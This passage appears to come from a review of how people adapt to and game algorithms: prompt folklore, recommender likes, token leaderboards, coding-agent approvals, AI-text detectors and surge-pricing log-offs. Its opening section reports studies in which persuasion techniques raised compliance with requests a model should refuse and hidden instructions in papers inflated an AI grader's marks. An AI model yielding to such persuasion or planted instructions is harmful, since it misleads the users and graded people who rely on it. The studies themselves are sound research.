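Wording has more influence over what a model recommends or agrees to do. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) measured how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions. Emotional wording raised endorsement by 12.9 points over neutral wording. The increase was significant in GPT-5.5 and four other models, but not in Claude Opus. Spreading the same information over several messages had an effect about half as large and much less reliable.

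An experiment summarised in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* added persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, to requests that GPT-4o mini should refuse. The model complied 72 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without them. The same page describes about 40,000 trials in which researchers hid instructions to an AI grader inside the papers it was marking. The hidden instructions inflated marks given by older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, by nearly 20 percentage points on average, but had almost no effect on most of the newest models.

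These results help explain why people believe in prompt tricks. A user who pleads with a chatbot may get a warmer or more agreeable answer and take the change as a sign of better thinking. This is a risk for someone seeking support for a hasty decision, because the chatbot may agree when it should raise objections.

### Advice that outlives the model

Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all give the popular advice to assign the model a role, such as a world-class programmer. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on six models from 2024 and 2025, using the GPQA questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro. The roles did not reliably improve accuracy, even when they matched the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did improve on MMLU-Pro, by about nine points when told that it was an engineering expert. But Gemini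 2.5 Flash improved by about ten points on GPQA when told that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up.

Roles can also do harm. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 42 percent of attempts, typically because it lacked the expertise. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, still called roles "immensely useful" for changing the style of a response.

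"Think step by step" has a better record, although its value is shrinking. Wharton Generative AI Labs report that it modestly raised the average accuracy of models that answer straight away. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained very little and took 20 to 80 percent longer. A person who learned the phrase when it worked may keep using it out of habit after an update has made it nearly pointless, and nothing on the screen shows the change.

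### How a useless phrase earns a reputation

Chatbots give different answers to the same request. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that if you ask a hard question 25 or 30 times, "you only get the right answer a few times". Anyone who adds a phrase to a request will sometimes get a good answer, and will rarely resend the request without the phrase to compare.

Suppose a chatbot gives a satisfactory answer 60 percent of the time, whether or not the prompt includes a certain phrase. Many users each try the phrase on three requests. The table shows how their results would be distributed.

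| Satisfactory answers out of three | Share of users |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| One | 28.8% |
| Two | 43.2% |
| Three | 21.6% |

Nearly 65 percent of users get at least two satisfactory answers and could fairly say the phrase usually works. If 1,000 people try it, about 216 get a satisfactory answer every time, and only 64 never do. The 216 have more to post about, so the advice on forums will favour the phrase. People also tend to try a trick just after a bad answer. In this example, the next answer is satisfactory 60 percent of the time with or without the phrase, so most people see an improvement as soon as they add it.

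A small comparison reveals little about whether adding a phrase to a request improves the results. Suppose the phrase has no effect and requests succeed 60 percent of the time. If a user makes three requests with the phrase and three without, those with it will succeed more often in 34 percent of such comparisons, less often in 34 percent, and equally often in the rest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a phrase that raised the success rate from 60 to 70 percent, the user would need about 350 requests of each kind.

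Psychologists call a belief like this an illusion of causality. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gives an example in which an outcome occurs in 40 out of 100 cases with a supposed cause and 40 out of 100 without it. The supposed cause makes no difference, but a person who remembers only the cases where it was present has 40 apparent successes. The three language models tested in the paper also tended to infer causes where there were none, so asking a chatbot whether a phrase works is a poor check.

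A useless phrase usually adds only a few words to a prompt, so people have little reason to drop it. Relying on a threat to the AI instead of checking its answer could do the user more harm.

Ordinary users may need this warning less than forum members do. For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), Xue, Oh and colleagues recruited 937 American adults in November 2024, asked them to look up assigned topics with ChatGPT and analysed 747 of the conversations. Only 19.1 percent of users tried any of eight recognised prompting strategies. The most common was explaining the context of the question, which 75 people did, while five gave the model a role. The list did not include being polite, offering tips or making threats, so the share of people with some habit of this kind could be higher.

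### Changing what listeners believe

People can adapt to an algorithm whether or not doing so helps them. Music and video services learn from what users play, skip and like, and their designers commonly assume that a like is a response to the song alone. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*.

They contrast naive users, who do whatever is most enjoyable now, with strategic ones. For example, suppose a cat video would give someone 3 points of enjoyment. They believe that watching it will fill their next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 1 point each, instead of a mixture worth 2 points each. Watching brings 3 + 10 = 13 points and skipping brings 20, so they skip a video they would have enjoyed, and the company records a lack of interest. (The points are invented, but Cen and colleagues use a similar example.)

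The two hypotheses were that strategic users would behave differently depending on what they believed the algorithm tracked, and on whether they expected to receive recommendations based on their behaviour. Naive users would ignore both.

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed 657 of them after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. They told a random half that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what people in general like.

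Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group got no such information. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone, so the songs could not explain any difference between the groups.

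People told that likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes in the session, about 80 percent more than the 6.4 from people told that listening time mattered. Compared with the group given no information, the first group gave about three more and the second about three fewer. Evidence that people also varied their listening time to send a signal was weak and not statistically significant.

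The promise of recommendations had effects of a similar size. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song, as if they were giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations used the other controls more, although the instructions never mentioned those controls. People who were told about listening time also gave fewer likes without being asked to. These results rule out simple obedience, but not a wish to be helpful. The people who expected no recommendations had still been told that their behaviour would teach the researchers about musical taste, and a cooperative person would give that information in whatever form the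 algorithm could read.

One result fits the helpful explanation better than the strategic one. If people adapt to get better songs, information about the algorithm should affect those who will receive songs more than those who won't. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people carry over strategic habits from services such as Spotify even when they have nothing to gain. That is possible, but the experiment cannot separate habit from helpfulness. The evidence that beliefs change behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do.

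Participants' answers to a follow-up survey support the strategic reading. Fifty-three percent said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, and nearly half described doing something similar on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods or used a private browsing mode, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it.

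Companies can't assume that a like always means the same thing. A music service might announce that listening time now counts most, and then see likes and dislikes fall from 11.7 to 6.4 per session. An analyst who treated them as plain preferences would conclude that listeners had become much less interested, although their tastes and the songs were the same. A model trained on the old likes would also misjudge people who had heard the announcement. Implicit feedback to a chatbot could mislead in the same way.

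Strategic behaviour need not make the data worse. Roy's machinists slowed down to hide what they could do, whereas many of these listeners seem to have been trying to make their tastes clearer. Cen and colleagues could not tell whether the extra likes were more informative than ordinary behaviour or exaggerated mild preferences, because they had no separate measure of what people enjoyed. They could have asked participants to rate the same songs a week later, when nothing depended on the rating, and checked which group's likes best predicted those ratings.

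### Stakes, shared learning and long use

Participants in the music study risked only a few bad song recommendations. A driver who misjudges an algorithm can lose a day's pay, and might study it more carefully or be too afraid to experiment. One result from the music study hints that stakes matter. Among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week, the promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest.

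Participants also worked alone, whereas drivers and chatbot users compare notes, which can correct a false theory or spread it to thousands of people. An experiment could test this by letting some participants read earlier participants' tips, including some the researchers know to be useless, and counting how many tips stay in use.

Ten minutes with a player that picks songs at random is also too short for anyone to learn whether a like has any effect. Over months, a listener might notice a real effect, or might mistake a coincidence for one, as people do when a useless phrase seems to work. The prompt tests don't involve users, so a script that pastes "please" in front of a finished question cannot show whether people who are polite to a chatbot also explain themselves better or give up less quickly.

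## Surveys and case reports from offices and universities

More is at stake in offices and universities than in the music experiment, because people's pay, grades and reputations can depend on how they use AI or how much they seem to use it. Evidence of how they respond comes mostly from surveys, interviews and press reports. Researchers have also compared software logs with the work people produced, and audited the programs universities use to look for AI-written text.

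### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

AI models process text in tokens, which average about four characters. AI companies charge by the token, so an employer can easily count how many each employee uses. In 2026 some technology companies treated this count as a sign of productivity, and some employees began using more tokens just to raise it. The practice became known as *tokenmaxxing*.

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard that one employee built independently. It listed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times that average. Munis estimates that this person alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The real cost was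 probably lower, because coding agents repeatedly send a model the same text, and AI companies usually charge less for repeated text.

Some Meta employees left agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) running for hours to raise their count. The leaderboard was unofficial, but Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and its new review system offered large bonuses to top performers. The leaderboard came down two days after The Information reported on it. The notice on the site said this was because its data had leaked, not because of gaming, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal.

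Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which some employees said that colleagues were automating unnecessary tasks to use more tokens. Those accounts are second-hand, but Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an employee who admitted doing this to raise their ranking, after being told in a performance review that they used AI too little. The employee called maximising the ranking "the most fun I've had at work". Burawoy's machinists also enjoyed their game, but theirs produced more parts for their employer, while this one increased Amazon's computing bill.

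Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several believed managers were watching anyway. This folk theory was at least partly right if the story about the performance review is accurate. A promise not to use a measure has little effect when employees cannot check it and a manager has just complained about their usage.

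Amazon closed Kirorank in May 2026. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice president told staff the leaderboard had been well meant but had raised costs, and that Amazon said it had never been an official or approved tool. Amazon did have an official target, which Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, puts at more than 80 percent of developers using AI each week. The company also adopted a measure that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is closer to what Amazon wants than a token count, but it requires someone to decide which code is useful.

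In October Amazon published a memo to its engineers that called token counts "deeply flawed" but defended their careful use because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon advised managers to ask why the lightest users avoid AI and to check whether the heaviest users' output has grown. It also told engineers to document cases where AI did not help, calling each one "a finding, not a failing". This gives engineers a way to object openly instead of faking their usage, though they may first wait to see what happens to colleagues who object. Amazon does not say in the memo whether token counts affect formal reviews or promotions.

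Microsoft instead limited how much its engineers could spend on AI, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. A limit stops the most expensive attempts to inflate usage but does not show which of the remaining uses are worthwhile.

### What an engineer's token spending measures

Token counts may be a poor guide to productivity even when nobody inflates them. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, tested this at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They matched five weeks of token use by 404 engineers with their commits (sets of changes saved to a shared codebase). JetBrains had set no target for token use, so the engineers had little reason to pad it.

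In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 percent more commits. The median active week had eight commits, so this was less than one extra. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the week at the 90th percentile used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th.

Part of the gap reflects useful work that never becomes a commit. JetBrains also surveyed 412 employees, and in 89 percent of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something other than coding, such as analysis, brainstorming or research. Another part reflects model choice. In weeks when people used a newly released model, they used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits, so a leaderboard would partly rank them by how soon they switched.

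This makes gaming hard to detect. Suppose one engineer doubles their token use by planning a difficult project with an agent, while another doubles theirs by having an agent summarise the same files all night. Both rise in the ranking without making more commits. A manager who followed Amazon's advice and checked the heaviest users' output could easily suspect the first engineer too.

Amazon claims that token counts correlate with output but published no figures to support this. Its memo describes teams that adopted AI most and delivered more, but those teams may have been better to begin with. At JetBrains, the link between tokens and commits was no stronger for teams than for individuals. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that even if the whole association were causal, a target that doubled an engineer's token use would raise their commits by about 10 percent, with a plausible range of 2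 to 25 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite a company that instead set a target for output, telling engineers to double the number of code changes they merged. They did, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold.

JetBrains builds AI coding tools, so some of its engineers' token use may have been product testing, and commit counts don't measure code quality. But token use and commits are only weakly related, which is a reason not to judge engineers by their token use even where nobody inflates it. Meta has since told its engineers that it will not use token counts to evaluate their impact. The reports of inflated usage are still anecdotal, as Agarwal and colleagues put it, so the share of Meta's 60 trillion tokens that was padding is unknown.

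### Hiding AI use

While some Amazon employees exaggerated their use of AI, other office workers hid theirs. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, accountancy, software and marketing between December 2024 and January 2025 for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026). Many removed signs of AI from their work, though a reader could not tell why from the finished document. Some wanted to avoid disapproval, while others thought the AI's draft was not good enough and took pride in correcting it.

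A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and did not mention it. "She thought I was a genius," he told the researchers. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues, who she thought looked down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because her employer's AI policy was still a draft, although she believed everyone used it. Other interviewees saw no reason to mention their AI use. One software engineer said nobody in his office cared how the work got done.

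Most of these interviewees expected disapproval but had not experienced it, so it is unclear whether their silence reflected an informal norm. A marketing coordinator suspected that colleagues had doubts about AI but had never heard one express them. A writer of contract bids described something closer to a norm when she said she teased colleagues whose text read like unedited chatbot output. She used AI herself, so she was enforcing a rule against careless use.

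Their fears had some basis. Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which others trusted people less, found them less credible and thought their work was worse when they disclosed using AI. Hiding AI use can therefore make sense for an individual but harm the organisation. The colleague with the broken spreadsheet did not learn that AI could fix it, and an employer who doesn't hear about AI use cannot write sensible rules for it. The interviews predate the leaderboards of 2026, and an engineer at a company that ranks people by token use may now have more to fear from seeming to use AI too little.

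Surveys give larger numbers, but they are no easier to interpret. Xia and colleagues write that 53 percent of employees do not tell their employers about their AI use, citing a 2024 survey of 31,000 knowledge workers by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which sell AI products. In Microsoft's own summary, the 53 percent are AI users who worry that using it for important work makes them look replaceable. That worry could lead people to hide their use, but the figure doesn't show how many do. At JetBrains, also a vendor, 55 percent of those who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and some of those suspicions were probably wrong.

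People can also hide the work they do to make AI usable. In the 2025 account by Lee and colleagues, the university employee who condensed a spending log so that Copilot could read it developed the program in private after running into office politics. The employee said that a manager had publicly questioned their job title, and that a senior leader had demanded that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. The employee then took the project to academics in other faculties and a research centre.

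The result was what researchers call a shadow system, software that does an organisation's work outside its official control. Someone who saw only the finished reports could conclude that Copilot handled the log well, and the university could buy more of it without budgeting for the work that made it function. If the employee left, there might be nobody to maintain the program. The manager and the senior leader may have had good reasons for wanting central control.

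### Approving coding agents' actions

Coding agents write software, run commands, read files and connect to other services. Many ask for permission before each risky action so that a person can consider it first. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about what they do before they approve a request.

Sixty-three percent of the developers checked the code that agents wrote against the requirements, 56 percent inspected a list of the exact changes, and 53 percent tried to understand the agent's approach. They paid less attention to what agents did while working. Only 20 percent logged or audited agents' actions, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to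 36 percent for using the internet or outside services.

The overall figure, 64 percent, is higher than any of the seven because it counts every developer who waved through at least one type. If the seven habits were unrelated, it would have been more than 80 percent, so the same developers tended to wave through several types.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more cautious about approving actions. Sixty-one percent of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards may not make up for this, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

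Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who did not. Differences in how often and how long they had used agents did not explain the gap. Lax review may have led to the awareness, since people who approve requests without close review may see more go wrong.

Approving without close review is not always careless. Some actions are familiar and harmless, and Wu and colleagues did not ask whether developers had pre-approved such actions in their settings. They also cite usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but interrupted the agent more often too. These users may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, instead of judging each request. If so, approval records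 leave out much of their supervision.

More frequent approval requests could make supervision worse. Half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree. The correlation was weak, but it fits the earlier finding that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

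Wu and colleagues found that the independence developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation, and differences between activities such as testing and planning for 2 percent. They did not ask about teams' unwritten rules, so this could mean that approval is a personal habit, or that teams have strict but different norms, which a survey of unconnected individuals cannot detect. To find out, researchers would have to ask whole teams what happens to a member who approves a destructive command without reading it. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams explicitly agree on which actions need approval and who checks their effects.

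### Writers and AI-text detectors

Universities usually want to know whether a student did the thinking, but the AI-text detectors they use estimate from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors on the abstracts of 642 published papers, 306 of them from before chatbots became common. They also had an AI model polish each abstract and write a new one from the paper. They then put all the texts through a commercial rewriting tool sold to make AI text pass as human. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged as AI-written.

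| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts by AI, 2023–25 papers | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25 after the rewriting tool | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The first row shows no false alarms in 306 texts, but the true rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag about 500. Student essays may also produce more false alarms than published abstracts.

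Some of the flagged recent originals probably involved AI, so the flags are not confirmed false accusations. Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts and 2 percent of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues suggest that detectors react to academic vocabulary, which was associated with higher scores. But neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–15, so style cannot fully explain the theology result unless theologians' style has since changed. Greater use of AI in theology is at least as likely an explanation.

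A student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to polish it is therefore much more likely to be flagged by a detector than one who has a chatbot write it and then uses a rewriting tool. Whether polishing breaks the rules depends on the university, and the AI model in this test did more than correct grammar. But a detector's score cannot measure how much of the argument was the student's own.

Rewriting tools can also damage a text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether 11 commercial tools preserved numbers, names and passages in quotation marks, using 20 suitable documents per tool. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in seven to 13 of its 20 documents.

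Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases or terms rather than statements by real people. The tools altered numbers or names in between 11 and 58 percent of the documents that contained any. The samples are small, and AI systems rather than people checked the program that found the changes. Even so, a writer who uses such a tool to avoid a false accusation could submit an incorrect figure under their own name.

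Wang and colleagues also asked a general-purpose AI model who had written various texts. The model was better than four specialised detectors at telling human writing from AI rewrites, but at a cutoff of 50 percent probability it still labelled 24 percent of 92 human-written passages from American government agencies as AI. A program can be good at ranking texts by how likely they are to be AI-written and still mislabel far too many human ones.

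Honest writers have good reason to adapt to detectors, but the evidence that they do so is thin. A lecturer interviewed by Xia and colleagues removed words such as "delves" that his university's guidelines list as signs of AI, but he did use AI for his writing, so his case does not show that honest writers do the same. Xia and colleagues also cite research showing that "delve" became notably rarer once people knew it was associated with AI. Word counts cannot show how many of the people who dropped it were AI users and how many were honest writers who feared looking like one.

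Keeping drafts is a more useful precaution. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities treat a detector's score as weak evidence and look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. Students who expect this have reason to save every version, although neither audit examined how many do. If universities required a revision history, it would become another proxy and count against students who write on paper or in a single sitting. Asking students to explain their argument in person tests their understanding more directly but takes far more staff time.

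### What was measured and what was wanted

| Case | What the organisation wanted | What it measured or saw | How people got around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token leaderboards | Useful work done with AI | Tokens used | Ran agents on pointless tasks |
| Hidden AI use | Good work, and knowledge of how staff produce it | Disclosures and visible signs of AI | Kept quiet and edited out the signs |
| Agents' requests for approval | A person's judgement on each risky action | Clicks on "approve" | Approved without close review |
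| AI-text detectors | The student's own thinking | Wording that resembles AI text | Used rewriting tools |

These failures need different remedies. Amazon could drop its leaderboard without losing much because it had other ways to judge engineers' work. Approval prompts serve a sensible purpose, so the remedy is probably to prompt users less often and show more clearly what an action will change. An employer whose staff hide their AI use may first have to decide which uses it allows, which the cybersecurity engineer's employer had not done. A better detector would not solve the universities' problem, because students can submit the same sentence whether or not they understood the argument.

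Of the four cases, only the inflated token counts and the unread approvals clearly involve gaming. A lecturer who rewrites a weak AI draft in his own voice hides his use of AI but also improves the text.

### Why self-reports mislead in both directions

People understate rule-breaking in surveys when they fear the consequences, and those with the most to fear may never take part. Xia and colleagues excluded anyone whose employer banned AI, the people with the strongest reason to hide using it. People also forget what they do without thinking, so a developer who approves a request on reflex may not remember it when a survey asks about the past month.

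Other pressures inflate the numbers. The Amazon employee who enjoyed gaming the leaderboard may have exaggerated their success, and journalists are more likely to quote a striking story than a dull one. If ten people have watched one colleague run pointless tasks, a survey that asks about colleagues could also count that person ten times.

This makes it hard to interpret a gap that Xia and colleagues cite, in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40 percent lower than their reports of others' use. Suppose 48 percent of a company's staff say they use AI, but the staff think, on average, that 80 percent of their colleagues do. The true figure could be 80 percent if many users are hiding their use, 48 percent if everyone is honest but overestimates how many others use it, or anything in between.

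Some survey answers do not come from honest participants. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of the 583 submissions to a survey that paid $6. They rejected 251 because the respondents finished implausibly fast, and five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One answer that passed the automatic checks began "A strong survey response would be:". Careless or machine-written answers could push the results in either direction.

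Sincere answers can be wrong too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

Comparing answers with software logs would expose many of these errors, but it conflicts with the anonymity that encourages people to be honest. JetBrains kept its survey anonymous, so nobody could check an engineer's answers against their token use.

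A list experiment avoids part of this conflict. Researchers give half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have run AI tasks only to raise my usage figures". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20 percent of people have done it, but no individual has had to admit it. This removes some of the fear but doesn't correct for faulty memory. To measure approval habits without a survey, a company could insert harmless test requests that a careful reader would refuse and count how many people approve them.

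## Formal models and price data on when gaming pays

Researchers can study some gaming without asking anyone to admit to it. For example, they have used formal models and public prices to examine ride-hailing drivers who log off together to raise fares. Uber and similar companies add a surge fee when passengers outnumber available drivers, so drivers can fake a shortage by turning off their apps, then turn them back on once the fare has risen.

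### Talk of logging off

Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net. In an exchange that the University of Warwick publicised in 2017, one driver told the others to "stay logged off until surge". Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week.

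Sekani Wright, a Los Angeles driver, thought this was mostly talk. In *Your Private Driver*, Wright (2017) wrote that at most a few dozen drivers ever committed to a log-off, in a city with thousands on the road. Wright argued that drivers outside the group would take the waiting passengers before fares rose much, and that passengers could also wait. If a surge did appear, everyone would return at once and end it. Wright also said the researchers had misunderstood how Uber pays drivers.

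The forum evidence is also thin because several papers may be relying on one driver's remark. What looks like the same post, from a London forum in 2015, also appears in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022).

Better evidence comes from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. According to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers waited in a car park there for the evening rush, and several times a night they all turned off their apps for a minute or two. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes a driver who said they logged off five minutes before a plane landed and got surges of $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed.

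Wright's objections are weaker at an airport. The drivers shared one car park, so they could agree on a plan and see who was taking part, and they knew when passengers would arrive. A log-off might therefore work there but not in a nightlife district.

### A game for two drivers

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, reduce the problem to two drivers who compete for an average of *D* customers, where *D* lies between 1 and 2. If *D* is 1.2, for example, there is always one customer, and a second appears a fifth of the time. Each driver either stays online or logs off briefly. With *S* drivers online, the fare is the base fare if *S* is at least *D*, and otherwise:

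fare = base fare + maximum surge × (*D* − *S*) / *D*

A driver who logs off comes back to collect the higher fare before the software lowers it again. But if the other driver stayed online, that driver has already taken the first customer, and the one who logged off gets only what is left.

The table shows this calculation for a base fare of $10. In the formulas, F₂, F₁ and F₀ are the fares with two, one and no drivers online.

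| This driver | Other driver | Expected earnings | $10 maximum surge, *D* = 1.2 | $10 maximum surge, *D* = 1.8 | $5 maximum surge, *D* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on | Stays on | *D*/2 × F₂ | $6.00 | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| Stays on | Logs off | F₁ | $11.67 | $14.44 | $10.83 |
| Logs off | Stays on | (*D* − 1) × F₁ | $2.33 | $11.56 | $2.17 |
| Logs off | Logs off | *D*/2 × F₀ | $12.00 | $18.00 | $9.00 |

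A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither driver would gain by changing their own choice alone. With a $10 maximum surge and *D* = 1.2, both logging off and both staying on are equilibria. If the other driver logs off, logging off earns $12.00 and staying on earns $11.67. If the other driver stays on, logging off earns $2.33 and staying on earns $6.00. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both drivers do best if both log off, but logging off is the better bet only for a driver who is at least 92 percent sure that the other will do the same.

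When *D* rises to 1.8, each driver does better by logging off whatever the other does, so the two don't need to trust each other or agree on a plan. There are nearly enough customers for both, so the driver who returns second still has an 80 percent chance of a ride, at a higher fare.

With a $5 maximum and *D* = 1.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both drivers would earn more if both logged off ($9.00 each) than if both stayed on ($6.00 each), but each earns more by staying on, whatever the other does. A driver who breaks an agreement to log off gains $1.83, so an informal norm can sustain the agreement if the other drivers' disapproval feels worse than losing that amount. Roy's machinists put similar pressure on anyone who worked too fast, and drivers who share a car park can apply such pressure more easily than strangers on a forum.

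These results assume that passengers pay any fare. In practice some will wait or take a train, which makes logging off riskier. Schröder and colleagues also warn that lowering the limit on surge fees can encourage log-offs. Suppose *D* is 2 and every extra dollar puts off 3 percent of customers. If the maximum surge fee is $10, one driver logs off and the other earns more by staying on ($15.00 instead of $14.00), because a $20 fare would put off too many customers. If the maximum is $5, the fare with both drivers offline is only $15. If one driver logs off, the other then earns $12.75 by logging off too, compared with $12.50 for staying on, so both log off.

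### Prices on 137 routes

To look for log-offs outside Washington, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019, covering 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They subtracted the base fare from each estimate to isolate the surge fee, then measured how often and how sharply it changed.

At Reagan National, where drivers had already admitted to the practice, the surge fee stayed up during the rush hour, when traffic keeps drivers busy. It also jumped repeatedly between about 7 p.m. and 3 a.m. These later surges lasted about 20 minutes and usually reached about $10, because Uber had capped the fee after the press reports. On the evening that Schröder and colleagues examined most closely, the number of seats on arriving planes explained only about a tenth of the variation in the fee. The fee for Uber's premium service hardly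 moved, though a crowd of passengers would be expected to raise it too.

Places with similar price patterns included Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two locations in New York. These patterns match what the game predicts when drivers log off, but they don't prove that drivers did so. Uber does not publish how many drivers are online, so the researchers could not check whether anyone had logged off. Real bursts of demand, such as hundreds of people leaving a full train at once, can produce similar patterns, and all 12 railway stations in the data had strong surges. Prices can also cycle without any plan by drivers. Yu and colleagues cite a model in which a pricing rule that switches between a high and a low fare is enough to make the number of drivers swing.

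The statistical test was also imperfect, because Los Angeles and Lisbon met the criteria for suspicious locations but did not show the frequent, strong price surges seen elsewhere. Uber could probably determine whether drivers coordinated by checking whether many at one location went offline together and returned minutes later. Zalmanson told ABC News that only the company could detect such patterns with near certainty.

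### Whether drivers gain as a group

In the two-driver game, drivers earn more when both log off. Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers at an airport, with fares and trip times loosely based on Reagan National. If everyone stayed online, drivers earned $12 an hour. They could raise the average by 20 percent, to $14.39, by keeping about 57 percent of all drivers offline at any time. But the offline drivers earned nothing while the rest collected $27.14 a ride, so the group had to take turns logging off. Each driver would do better by staying online while others logged off.

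Yu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion for drivers. In their model, drivers log off when the fare falls below one threshold and return when it rises above another. The fare then falls until they leave again. This cycle can be a Nash equilibrium, so nobody gains by dropping out alone. But in a sufficiently dense market, drivers as a group always end up with less than they would under a steady fare that balances the waiting costs of drivers and passengers. Some drivers get a high fare, but many others get a low one after the group has returned, and all of them lose time. Passengers who get a ride may pay less on average.

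The two results differ partly because fares in the airport simulation never fall below the base fare, whereas in Yu and colleagues' model they can fall well below the steady fare. Because fares can fall that far, Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead of a cap. Their rule of thumb is to set the floor at the fare where demand is double its steady level. If 100 passengers an hour want a ride at the steady fare of $20 and 200 would want one at $14, the floor would be $14.

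So a workaround can persist even though it hurts the people who use it. A company could not conclude that drivers benefit from logging off just because they do it every night. The drivers could not conclude this either, because they see the high fares they catch more easily than the rides they miss.

### Rules that expect gaming

A company can also anticipate users' likely response when it chooses its rule. *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) models a platform that sets fares and drivers' pay this way. The general problem is called strategic classification, and *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant.

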